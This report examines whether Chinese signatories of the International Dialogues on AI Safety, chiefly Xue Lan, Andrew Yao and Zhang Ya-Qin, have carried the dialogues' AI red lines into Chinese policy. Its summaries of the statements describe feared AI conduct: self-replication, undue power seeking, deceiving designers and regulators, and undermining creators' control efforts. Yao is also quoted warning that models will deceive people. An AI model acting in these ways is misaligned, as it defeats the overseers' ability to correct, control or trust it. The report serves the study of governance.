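# Chinese advisers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety: can they carry red lines into government policy?

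## The dialogues, their red lines and how experts advise the Chinese state

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings at which senior scientists and governance experts from China, the West and elsewhere discuss the most serious risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The first took place in October 2023 and the fifth in April 2026. Each time, the participants signed and published a joint statement. In the second statement, from Beijing in March 2024, they set out five red lines. A red line is a stated limit on what an AI system may do, or be able to do, that applies regardless of the benefits of crossing it.

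Four scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, runs the series. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

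Diplomats would call IDAIS a Track II dialogue. In such dialogues, non-officials from two countries meet, often with former officials present, and governments hear the results. IDAIS draws on more than two countries but works in much the same way.

Some of the Chinese participants also advise the state. Besides Yao and Zhang, they include Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Only governments can enforce the red lines that scientists agree on, so it matters a good deal whether these advisers can get wording from a closed meeting into official Chinese texts, and whether outsiders could tell if they had.

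### From Oxford to the Beijing red lines

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The participants published their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres, and to require developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to undergo independent audits. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies to match that share in their own funding.

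The signatories said that governments should define red lines, that developers should satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross them, and that any system that did would have to be shut down at once, along with all its copies. They left open what the red lines should be.

At the Beijing meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024, participants listed five limits, each with conditions, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They said the list was not exhaustive and would be extended at later meetings.

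- Autonomous replication or improvement. A system must not have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people both explicitly approve and assist. The limit also covers a system that creates a new AI system with abilities similar to its own or greater.
- Power seeking. No AI system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly". The signatories did not say how much is undue, or who judges.
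- Assisting weapon development. No AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. A model that offers no more than a textbook would presumably stays within the limit.
- Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Read literally, this leaves out a system that only assists a human attacker.
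- Deception. No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely it is, or how able, to cross any of the other four lines. Everyday falsehoods fall outside it.

The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so a model could breach the cyberattack limit without ever having attacked anything. The limit on power seeking concerns what a system does, and the weapons limit concerns what it adds to its users' abilities. The difference matters when drafting rules, because a regulator can test for an ability before release, while conduct may show only afterwards.

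None of the qualifying words is defined numerically. The signatories saw this problem and asked for methods to make the lines measurable before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them. They put the burden of proof on developers, who might meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. To enforce the lines, they proposed that states register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability, and that countries admit products to their markets only from places whose domestic rules meet a global standard. An international audit would determine which places qualify. They also repeated the Oxford call for developers and governments to spend a third of their AI research money on safety.

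### How the requests changed

In Venice in September 2024, the participants turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes requiring frontier developers to show their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. A new idea, the early-warning threshold, made this more workable. It is a measured level of capability at which a developer or government must take notice before a system reaches a red line. Limited testing is enough below the threshold, but above it the developer must provide a safety case, which the signatories described as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve that case before further training or deployment.

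The Venice signatories also wanted national safety authorities to meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans. They called for research into verification so that one state could check another's claims about its AI systems, perhaps eventually through mechanisms on the chips themselves. Futurism, an American technology news site, found the statement relatively vague about what the risks were. That is fair of the Venice text alone, since its signatories relied on the Beijing list for the details.

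The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and dealt mainly with deception and with loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The signatories said that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows Chinese AI safety, noted in its *Special Edition* (2025) that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. The participants asked for mandatory safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and global red lines that outsiders can verify. The organisers' summary describes these red lines as limits on what AI may do, and Concordia AI likewise called them behavioural red lines. The emphasis had changed since the Beijing meeting, where most of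 the red lines ruled out abilities.

The dialogue's focus changed more sharply in London in April 2026, at a meeting hosted by the Safe AI Forum and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative at the Royal Society. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the statement in English and Chinese. The English version does not use the phrase "red line". The signatories wrote about the misuse of AI by terrorist groups, criminals and lone individuals, who they said would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year on current trends. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader future risks.

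The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. These thresholds should be set in a legal agreement and not left to voluntary promises alone. Defenders should get early access to a dangerous model so that they can fix weaknesses first, and other users should have to prove their identity. To guard against biological misuse, the signatories wanted developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to filter hazardous knowledge out of the training data. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

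The statements on cyberattacks show how much the signatories' request had changed. In Beijing they held that no system should be able to autonomously mount seriously damaging attacks. Two years later, in London, they wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and they concentrated on who gets to use such systems and when. Whether any system had by then crossed the Beijing limit depends on how one reads "autonomously". Either way, a government that followed the London statement would regulate access to the capability instead of forbidding it, as the Beijing statement would require.

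### Who signed, and which officials heard them

The table shows which statements the four advisers signed.

| Statement | Xue Lan | Andrew Yao | Zhang Ya-Qin | Fu Ying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | Signed | Signed | Probably signed; the lists disagree | Signed |
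| Shanghai, July 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed, on one list only | Signed |
| London, April 2026 | Not established | Signed | Signed | Not established |

The lists of signatories for the first four meetings are in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, available in a third-party copy of the dialogues' website. They agree with the other evidence except about Zhang. The copy's Venice list leaves Zhang out, although Zhang helped convene the meeting and *International Dialogues on AI Safety* labels Zhang a Venice signatory. It seems more likely that whoever compiled the list omitted the name than that Zhang did not sign. The copy's Shanghai list includes Zhang, but Concordia AI mentioned only Yao, Xue and Fu when it named some of the signatories. Yao and Zhang signed in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global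 AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), but whether Xue and Fu did is unknown.

All four signed the five red lines, and at least three also signed the Venice thresholds. Xue and Fu, the two with expertise in government and diplomacy, joined only once the dialogues had moved to Beijing.

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their proposed red lines to chief executives and senior Chinese officials, and the organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit that then housed the Safe AI Forum, gave the same account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* and named one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Neither account gives any official's name or ministry. The organisers were also describing their own guests, who would have given much the same impression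 if they were only being polite.

In Shanghai, the scientists again took their statement to senior officials and company executives after the talks. Concordia AI reported that Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and fellow participant, also spoke that week with Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Chen belongs to the Politburo, the group of 24 officials at the top of the Party. The official account of the conversation includes general remarks about balancing development with safety, but not which risks the visitors raised.

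No serving official of a Chinese ministry signed any of the first four statements. But two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, signed in Shanghai: Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and Hu Naying, who works there on AI governance. CAICT evaluates AI systems, advises on policy and helps write technical standards, so their signatures may matter as much for regulation as those of the four more famous advisers.

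### How outside experts reach Chinese decision-makers

In political science, a policy entrepreneur is a person outside formal power who invests effort and reputation in getting an idea adopted as policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) applied the term to an internationally connected group in China who, after the Bletchley summit, built a body that could talk to foreign governments about frontier AI risks and still fit China's domestic politics. That body became the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Policy entrepreneurs can reach decision-makers in several ways, some of which are much easier for outsiders to observe than others.

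One way experts advise the Chinese state is as counsellors to the State Council, China's cabinet. The premier appoints the counsellors, who study a question, submit proposals and comment on drafts such as the government's annual work report. Their names are public, and the office that supports them publicises some of their visits and meetings, but most of their proposals stay inside the government. Outsiders can therefore infer from the title that a counsellor has access, but can rarely tell what the counsellor advised.

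Ministries also set up standing committees of outside experts, who may come from universities, research institutes or companies. Xue Lan chairs one on AI governance. These committees leave more of a public record, since they may publish principles or guidelines under their own names and the ministry usually announces their members. But their minutes, which would show who proposed or removed a phrase, are not normally published. A committee's publications also do not bind the ministry that appointed it.

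Much advice reaches Chinese leaders through short internal reports, known as *neican* or "internal reference", which universities, think tanks and the state news agency Xinhua write for restricted circulation. A leader who finds a report useful may write a comment on it, called a *pishi*, and a favourable comment can prompt a ministry to act. Chinese universities often count a leader's comment as an academic achievement, which gives scholars a reason to value this route and universities a reason to announce some of the comments their reports earn. Universities seldom publish the reports themselves, so outsiders may know that a leader commented on an adviser's report but not what the report recommended.

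Very few experts lecture the Politburo. Its members hold regular study sessions at which a specialist explains a subject and the Party's general secretary then speaks. Xinhua reports the date, the topic, the general secretary's remarks and usually the lecturer's name, but the text of the lecture remains private. In April 2025 the lecturer on AI was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that AI which directed its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI thought this notable because Zheng had not spoken publicly about the safety of frontier systems before. It would be rash to infer from the July speech that he gave the Politburo the same warning in April. But the speech does show that a scientist who had lectured the Politburo shared one of the dialogues'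 central worries, although he appears on none of the first four IDAIS lists.

Technical standards are the most open channel. Companies, universities and institutes such as CAICT supply people to drafting groups, which work under official standards committees. The committees normally publish a draft for comment, and a finished national standard lists the organisations and individuals who drafted it. Outsiders can compare the draft with the final text and look for a signatory's name among the drafters, but they can't see the drafters' discussions. A standard may also be voluntary, so a red line can appear in one without binding anyone.

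The more influential of these channels generally seem to be less visible. A paper that goes straight to a senior leader may change policy without leaving a public record, whereas a drafter's contribution to a technical standard can be easy to document but have little effect. Public records will therefore show more minor influence than major influence.

### Four questions for each case

Zhang believes that the dialogues have already affected policy. In FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang described the IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, when they make policy and regulation. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, wrote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that unofficial statements,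 including those from Ditchley and Beijing, had informed later official negotiations.

Both claims may be right. But Zhang helped found the dialogues and cited no particular regulation, and a negotiator who has read a statement is "informed" by it even if the treaty uses none of its wording. Traceable influence is narrower, because outsiders must be able to support it with evidence on four questions, which cover timing, wording, route and other possible sources.

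An official text written before a dialogue cannot have drawn on it, though the same adviser might have contributed to both. A later publication date is weak evidence of influence by itself. Officials may work on a document for a year before they publish it, and the date that matters is when they settled the wording, which is usually secret. The influence of the Oxford statement is hard to isolate because it came out a day before a summit of governments on the same subject. Anything that Chinese officials wrote that winter could have taken its ideas from either event.

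The term "red line" is a poor marker of the dialogues' influence, because Chinese officials were using it (*hongxian*) for limits such as the minimum area of farmland long before anyone applied it to AI. The word *anquan* is worse, because it means both safety and security, so the same phrase can refer to AI accidents or to political stability. The Chinese version of the London statement uses it for AI safety, cybersecurity and national security. Better markers are unusual details, such as the demand for both human approval and human assistance before a system may copy itself, the idea of a system misleading regulators about the other red lines, or an early-warning threshold set below a red line.

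An official who repeated the figures in the London text would also reveal which language version they had used, because the two differ. The English has trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

The best evidence of a route from the dialogues into policy would be a signatory's name among the drafters of a document, or a dated submission to the body that issued it. The meeting with officials in Beijing is some evidence, but without names it can't be connected to any ministry's later work. Even a known route would show only that influence was possible, because advisers often give advice that nobody takes. Since so many of the channels are closed, it will often be unknown whether a route existed, which is different from knowing that none did.

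The hardest question is whether a rival source can be excluded, because ideas about AI risk came from many places in these years. The Carnegie Endowment gave a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, part of the credit for making AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China. Foreign companies' safety policies, the Bletchley summit, earlier Chinese documents and scientists like Zheng are other possible sources. Influence can also run from the government to the dialogues. Advisers who know what their government is ready to accept may bring its vocabulary into a dialogue, and the statement will then resemble official policy because officials used the words first.

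Suppose a dialogue ends in May with a statement that any AI system running a city's water pumps must hand control to a person within ninety seconds of an alarm. In November the water ministry publishes a rule with the same requirement, and one of the dialogue's signatories is listed among its drafters. The timing, the signatory's role and the ninety-second figure, which is easier to trace than a general phrase like "human control", all suggest that the dialogue influenced the rule. Then someone discovers that a pump manufacturers' association had put the same figure in a manual in February, and that all the ministry's engineers own a copy. The signatory may still have argued for the figure, perhaps decisively, but outsiders can no longer separate that person's influence from the manual's.

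## Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance

Xue Lan has the clearest formal advisory role of the four. He chairs the expert committee that advises China's science ministry on AI governance and has been a counsellor to the State Council. His field is public policy. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to work at Tsinghua. He helped lead its School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018 and now heads two other parts of the university, Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him among the governance experts at the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, so he probably contributed more to the passages on institutions than to those on dangerous abilities.

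### His appointments

Schwarzman College's *薛澜* (2022), a staff profile dated 31 October, lists Xue as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance, and Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), dated 16 July, still does.

It is harder to establish whether he is still a State Council counsellor. The 2022 profile also lists that post, so he held it by then. He was not among the eleven new counsellors named in gov.cn's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020), which covers a ceremony that August, so he must have joined either before then or in the following two years.

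Several other profiles call him a counsellor, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Schwarzman College's undated page, *薛澜*, repeats the 2022 text. The undated biographies from the Brookings Institution and in the World Economic Forum's *Xue Lan* list nearly the same posts, and all of them may go back to one old CV. The latest dated profile that calls him a counsellor is a speaker's biography in Caixin's *财新亚洲愿景论坛2024-嘉宾* (2024), the guest list of a business forum.

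The dated profiles after that do not list him as a counsellor. The title is missing from *Lan XUE* (2025), which SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI, posted in April of that year, and from the Fudan profile. *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), in the English-language Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, also omits it from the introduction to his speech. All three mention the AI committee. The Fudan profile also lists his membership of a State Council panel that assesses public administration as an academic discipline, a less prestigious position than counsellor.

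A missing title doesn't prove that he has lost the post. The Gansu provincial government's notice appointing him to an advisory committee, *甘肃省人民政府办公厅关于聘任甘肃省人民政府决策咨询委员会副主任、顾问委员和委员的通知* (2024), left out the counsellor title in the same year that Caixin included it. The Carnegie Endowment still called him an important external adviser to the State Council in June 2025, though that could refer to either his standing or a formal position. He has probably stopped being a counsellor, most likely in 2024 or 2025, but the evidence is thin. If so, he probably had this direct channel to the State Council when he signed the Beijing red lines and may have lost it by the time he spoke about loss of control in 2026.

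Even a serving counsellor has no authority over AI. *Premier calls for insightful and targeted suggestions from top advisers* (Hu, 2016) describes the Counsellors' Office as a think tank of the central government. Xue's remaining posts are further from AI policy. He serves in a personal capacity on the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration from August 2025 to July 2029, according to Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee*. He is also one of the leaders of CnAISDA, China's AI safety association.

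### The committee and its ethical norms

English texts call Xue's committee an expert, specialist or professional committee for the governance of "new generation" AI, a phrase from the State Council's 2017 AI development plan. The committee serves the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its best-known document is a code of ethics for AI, which the ministry announced on 25 September 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Code adopted*. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes an English translation of the code's general provisions.

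The Norms apply to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, including the officials who make policy on it. They contain six basic requirements and eighteen more specific ones. Under the fourth basic requirement, people must keep full power to make their own decisions. They may refuse a service that AI provides, withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and shut a system down at any time. The clause ends with "Ensure that AI is always under human control." Another requirement makes humans ultimately responsible for what AI does.

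The general provisions don't mention the subjects of the five Beijing limits: weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that copy themselves, seek power or deceive regulators. The committee wrote that its drafters had considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The right to refuse a service or leave a conversation fits those concerns, since it protects a customer who would rather deal with a person. The right to shut a system down comes closer to the concerns raised later in the dialogues, although the Norms don't cover what happens if the system resists.

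The document has little force. CSET's translators noted that it doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the Norms or mention penalties for breaking them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies, makes the same observation and lists the committee and the ministry together as the responsible bodies. The text therefore has official standing but is not law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party-run regulator of online content and algorithms, has more power over AI than the science ministry, so Xue's committee advises a ministry that would need other agencies' help to impose a red line on companies.

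Such texts may matter more than their legal status suggests, because binding rules tend to follow them. Xue's own institute at Tsinghua University describes Chinese AI governance as learning by doing. The government began with principles, then passed laws on data and cybersecurity, then wrote rules for particular technologies such as generative AI, and companies added voluntary commitments. This sequence would give a committee that writes principles an early say. But it doesn't show that the people who drafted the laws took anything from the committee, and privacy and data security would have needed laws even without it.

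An official Chinese body published the Norms, which demand human control of AI, in September 2021, two years before the scientists first met at Ditchley Park. When a later Chinese document states that AI must remain under human control, its drafters could have drawn on the Norms, so outsiders can't attribute that sentence to the dialogues. The Norms also had official sources. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from the German China research institute MERICS, traces the government's interest in AI ethics to the 2017 plan, in which it promised an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025.

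The dialogues may still have changed what the sentence means to the people who use it. In 2021 "human control" covered a patient who preferred a human doctor, and by 2026 Xue was applying it to frontier models that improve themselves. If officials have made the same shift, the dialogues may have helped, but the wording of official texts would not show the change.

### What he signs abroad and what he says at home

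According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Xue and the other signatories in Venice called AI safety a "global public good" because the risks of AI are worldwide. In economics, a public good is something that everyone can use at once and nobody can easily be excluded from, such as street lighting. Markets supply too little of it because people can use it without paying. The signatories concluded that states should set AI safety apart as an area for academic and technical cooperation, even while they compete elsewhere.

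In May 2026, according to Pekingnology, Xue took part in a discussion that US Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill about the risks and governance of advanced AI. The invitation suggests that some American politicians regard him as a useful guide to Chinese thinking. But any red lines he raised there would have reached American politicians, so his statements to Chinese audiences are better evidence of his influence on Chinese policy.

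Xue made his most striking domestic statement in an interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, from the end of July 2026 (translated in full by Pekingnology, 2026). He divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and "systemic" effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge. Near the end he mentioned a growing worry that frontier models might already have entered a dangerous phase, and said more people in the industry were asking whether to pause.

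When his interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly. He described AI that might go on improving itself without further help from human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become, and said, "That is a stage that must be avoided."

This is the closest he has come at home to a Beijing red line, the one that bars AI systems from copying or improving themselves without both human approval and human assistance. Xue's version in *People's Daily* mentions help from engineers but not approval or copying. This makes it weaker in one respect. Read literally, it would allow engineers to help a system improve itself without anyone's permission, which the Beijing red line forbids. But people speak loosely in interviews, and he may not have intended any difference.

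A speech he gave to a Tsinghua conference on the digital economy, which another Tsinghua institute published on 30 July, has a different emphasis. Xue argued that AI resembles the early motor car, which changed society only once there were roads, petrol stations, insurance and driving licences. He doubted that better models bring growth by themselves, and wanted China to build the institutions that would put AI to work. He mentioned auditing and certification and said humans should keep ultimate control, but he gave no warning about self-improvement. An official who heard only this speech would have thought of Xue mainly as an expert on AI adoption.

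In October he wrote about safety again, in an essay for the news service of Shandong province's state broadcaster, 闪电新闻's *薛澜：人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("Xue Lan: the current state and opportunities of global AI governance", 2026). Most of it concerns international institutions. In his final recommendation, Xue calls on countries to secure the "bottom line" (*dixian*) of safety together, but he never uses the Chinese term for a red line in the essay. His basic principle is that AI should always remain under human control, which in English is the same sentence as in the 2021 Norms. He then names three dangers that countries should work on together: the use of AI to design and synthesise chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control.

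The table compares the five Beijing limits with the committee's Norms and Xue's two main domestic statements on risk.

| Beijing limit, March 2024 | Norms, general provisions, 2021 | *People's Daily* interview, July 2026 | Essay, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or self-improvement | Absent | Self-improvement without engineers; copying absent | Absent |
| Power seeking | Absent | Absent, though AI should never become humanity's "master" | Absent |
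| Assisting weapon development | Absent | Only misuse in general | Present |
| Cyberattacks | Absent | Only misuse in general | Attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Deception | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Deception is the most surprising omission, because it was the main subject of the Shanghai meeting, whose statement Xue signed a year before the interview. He might reply that "loss of control" covers deception and power seeking, since both are ways people lose control. But a regulator can't test a model for something that general. The Beijing limit on misleading designers and regulators gives at least some idea of what to look for.

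Xue says he chose the essay's topics because they have the firmest international consensus behind them. For similar reasons, he recommends that countries begin by recognising one another's safety evaluations, since most of them agree on the need and the political sensitivity is manageable. He also expects the first round of official talks between China and the United States to give priority to a system, which he calls technical and non-political, for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. By that standard, a limit on AI that seeks power "unduly" would be a poor place to start.

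The essay includes more of the dialogues' institutional proposals than of their red lines. The Venice signatories had asked national authorities to agree on incident reporting, and the Shanghai participants wanted global red lines that outsiders could verify. Xue writes about notifying other countries of risks, and complains that principles have not become international rules that anyone can check or enforce. He calls the shortage of shared evaluations and standards a matter of survival. This emphasis fits his role in the dialogues as a governance expert. But diplomats discuss reporting and verification in many other fields, and they could have reached the same proposals without the Venice meeting.

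The essay also uses the phrase "public good", with two meanings. Xue writes that the world lacks technical public goods such as mutual recognition of evaluations, aligned standards and joint research, which is close to the Venice usage. Elsewhere he uses the phrase for things China provides to poorer countries, such as training and a weather-warning system now used in thirty countries. His *People's Daily* interviewer used it in this second sense, which is much easier for a government to accept because it gets credit for generosity without having to open its own laboratories to outsiders.

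### The praise around the warnings

In both domestic statements, Xue combined his warnings with approval of Chinese policy. In the interview he praised President Xi Jinping's "vision and foresight", said that no other country was as proactive in guiding AI, and described the Communist Party as particularly good at learning. He saw little reason to expect more from the United States in this area for now. In the essay he presented Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July as a systematic answer to the world's concerns, accused unnamed countries of disguising a technological blockade as governance, and defended the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

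Xue may have had to include some of this praise to discuss loss of control in the Party's newspaper, and he may simply believe some of it. He credits the principle of human control to China's consistent policy and mentions the dialogues in neither piece. A policy entrepreneur has good reason to do this, since leaders are more likely to act on an idea that is already theirs. But it means that neither piece provides evidence that the idea came from the dialogues in Beijing or Venice.

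Xue's praise also limits what he asks of the government. The Beijing signatories wanted domestic registration of powerful models and wanted developers to bear the burden of proving safety. In the interview and the essay, Xue does not ask the Chinese government to do either. He describes its regulators as quick to act and directs most of his recommendations at other countries or international bodies.

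### Whether Xue has carried a red line into policy

No official Chinese text yet shows traceable influence from the dialogues through Xue, though one idea close to a Beijing red line appeared under his name in the Party's newspaper.

The dialogues could not have influenced the 2021 Norms, which predate them. They could have influenced Xue's interview, which came 28 months after the Beijing meeting. But Xue gave the interview during the World AI Conference, just after Xi's speech there, and his interviewer asked about Xi's proposals. An official signal that AI risk was a welcome subject explains why the interview was published then better than a statement from 2024 does.

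The remark about engineers is the only wording distinctive enough to count as evidence, and it matches half of one limit. "Human control" can't count because it was already in the Norms. The essay's weapons and infrastructure items are common worries in many countries, and neither includes the Beijing qualifications, such as the requirement that a cyberattack be autonomous.

Xue's route into government is better documented than most advisers'. He signed the statements, chairs a ministry's committee and was for a time a counsellor, so he knew the ideas and had access to government. What he submitted through either post is unknown. *People's Daily* is an official outlet, but its editors may print a professor's warning in an interview without any ministry agreeing to act on it.

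Other sources of influence are the hardest to rule out, and Xue names some himself. He attributed the talk of a pause to people in the industry. In the essay he pointed to Mythos, a frontier model that can find large-scale cybersecurity weaknesses on its own, and to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, who he said had recently warned of loss of control. Chinese officials could have read about both without an adviser's help. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by an American research institute that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, includes Xue among the CnAISDA leaders who have voiced concern about AI's deadly potential. That is evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show where his concern came from or whether any ministry shares it.

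Influence may even have run from Xue's committee to the dialogues. The Chinese title of the Shanghai statement refers to ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI for the sake of human well-being. Four years earlier, Xue's committee had asked for human control and for AI that advances human welfare. The dates fit, but Western researchers use the same general language, so the resemblance does not prove that Xue introduced it to the dialogues. Still, it is as good as most of the evidence that the dialogues influenced Chinese policy.

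## Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, whose standing is scientific

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped found the dialogues, and both have warned Chinese audiences about the dangers of AI. Unlike Xue Lan, neither appears to hold a formal post advising the Chinese government on AI. Any influence they have on policy probably comes from their reputations and personal contacts, which leave fewer records than formal committee work.

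### The search for a government post

In November 2017 the science ministry set up a strategic advisory committee on AI with 27 members. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists Xue as a member, but not Yao or Zhang. When Tsinghua University reported on the London meeting in June 2026, it gave only university positions for Yao and Zhang.

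Zhang's closest thing to an official role is a seat on the AI Experts Committee, which the CAC, the internet regulator, announced at its annual conference in Wuzhen in November 2024. Jiang and Cao (2024) reported in *China creates AI advisory body, with Alibaba Cloud founder as chief expert* that the committee has about 170 members. They include the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and delegates from American companies. The CAC's director said the committee aimed to foster international cooperation. A committee that large, with so many foreign members, seems better suited to presenting China's views abroad than to advising on domestic rules. Still, Zhang may have met some of the people who write those rules.

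Zhang's nationality may also matter. Jiang and Cao call him Chinese-American, and Tsinghua University lists him as a foreign academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Foreign nationality makes a sensitive appointment less likely, though it would not bar him from every expert panel.

Ministries appoint many expert groups, so a man's absence from one list is only weak evidence that he does not advise the government. For example, the education ministry announced its own group of AI experts in the *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment* (2018), and Yao and Zhang could each have sat on that group or on a less prominent one.

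### Yao's standing and Xi's letter

Yao won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation and is the only Chinese scientist to have won it. He spent about thirty years at American universities before moving in 2004 to Tsinghua, where he created the Yao Class, a very selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China and thinks he has influence in policy circles. A founder who once took his classes might also listen to him about a dangerous model, though that would be influence on a company, not on the state.

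On 11 June 2024, three months after Yao signed the Beijing red lines, Xi Jinping replied to a letter from him. According to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), Yao had described his twenty years of teaching and research at Tsinghua and promised to contribute to China's "great rejuvenation". Xi praised Yao's patriotism, teaching and scientific work, and asked him to keep exploring ways for China to train its own innovators, to bring disciplines together, and to help the country become self-reliant in science and technology.

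The Chinese text of Xi's letter is only a few sentences long and does not mention AI safety, or even AI. Yao kept to the same subjects in public, promising to do more to nurture talent and promote interdisciplinary work (Zhao, 2024, *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*). He may have raised the dangers of AI in his own letter, which Xinhua only summarised, but if he did, Xi chose not to respond to that part.

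### Yao's warnings at home

Just over three weeks later, Yao spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and he questioned whether they could coexist with it. He warned that if nobody acted, "we are going to be eliminated." *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech as an example of the strong claims he makes inside China as well as abroad.

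Sheehan reports that at the conference Yao and Zhou Bowen, director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted researchers to shift urgently towards safety. But Gao Wen of Peking University described artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, as a distant possibility. Gao had lectured the Politburo on AI, so an official in the audience who wanted to wait could have cited a respected scientist in support.

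In June 2025, Yao said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," a remark MIRI quotes from a Hong Kong newspaper. He also called for attention to existential risks. The Shanghai dialogue, held a month later, dealt largely with deception. Yao's warning was broader than the Beijing limit, which covers only deception of designers and regulators, but it was a prediction and did not specify what a regulator should forbid.

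A month later, again at the World AI Conference, Yao explained his concern in more technical terms. He told the financial news service Yicai that general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Designers can often prove what a traditional algorithm will do with any input, but nobody can yet do this for a large model. The Beijing signatories had listed mathematical proofs as one way developers might show that a system was safe, and Yao's concern helps explain why a theorist would want them.

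He also recommended Shanghai, his birthplace, as a hub for AI safety governance, citing its ability to attract foreign experts. A city government can act on this recommendation much more easily than on a warning about human extinction.

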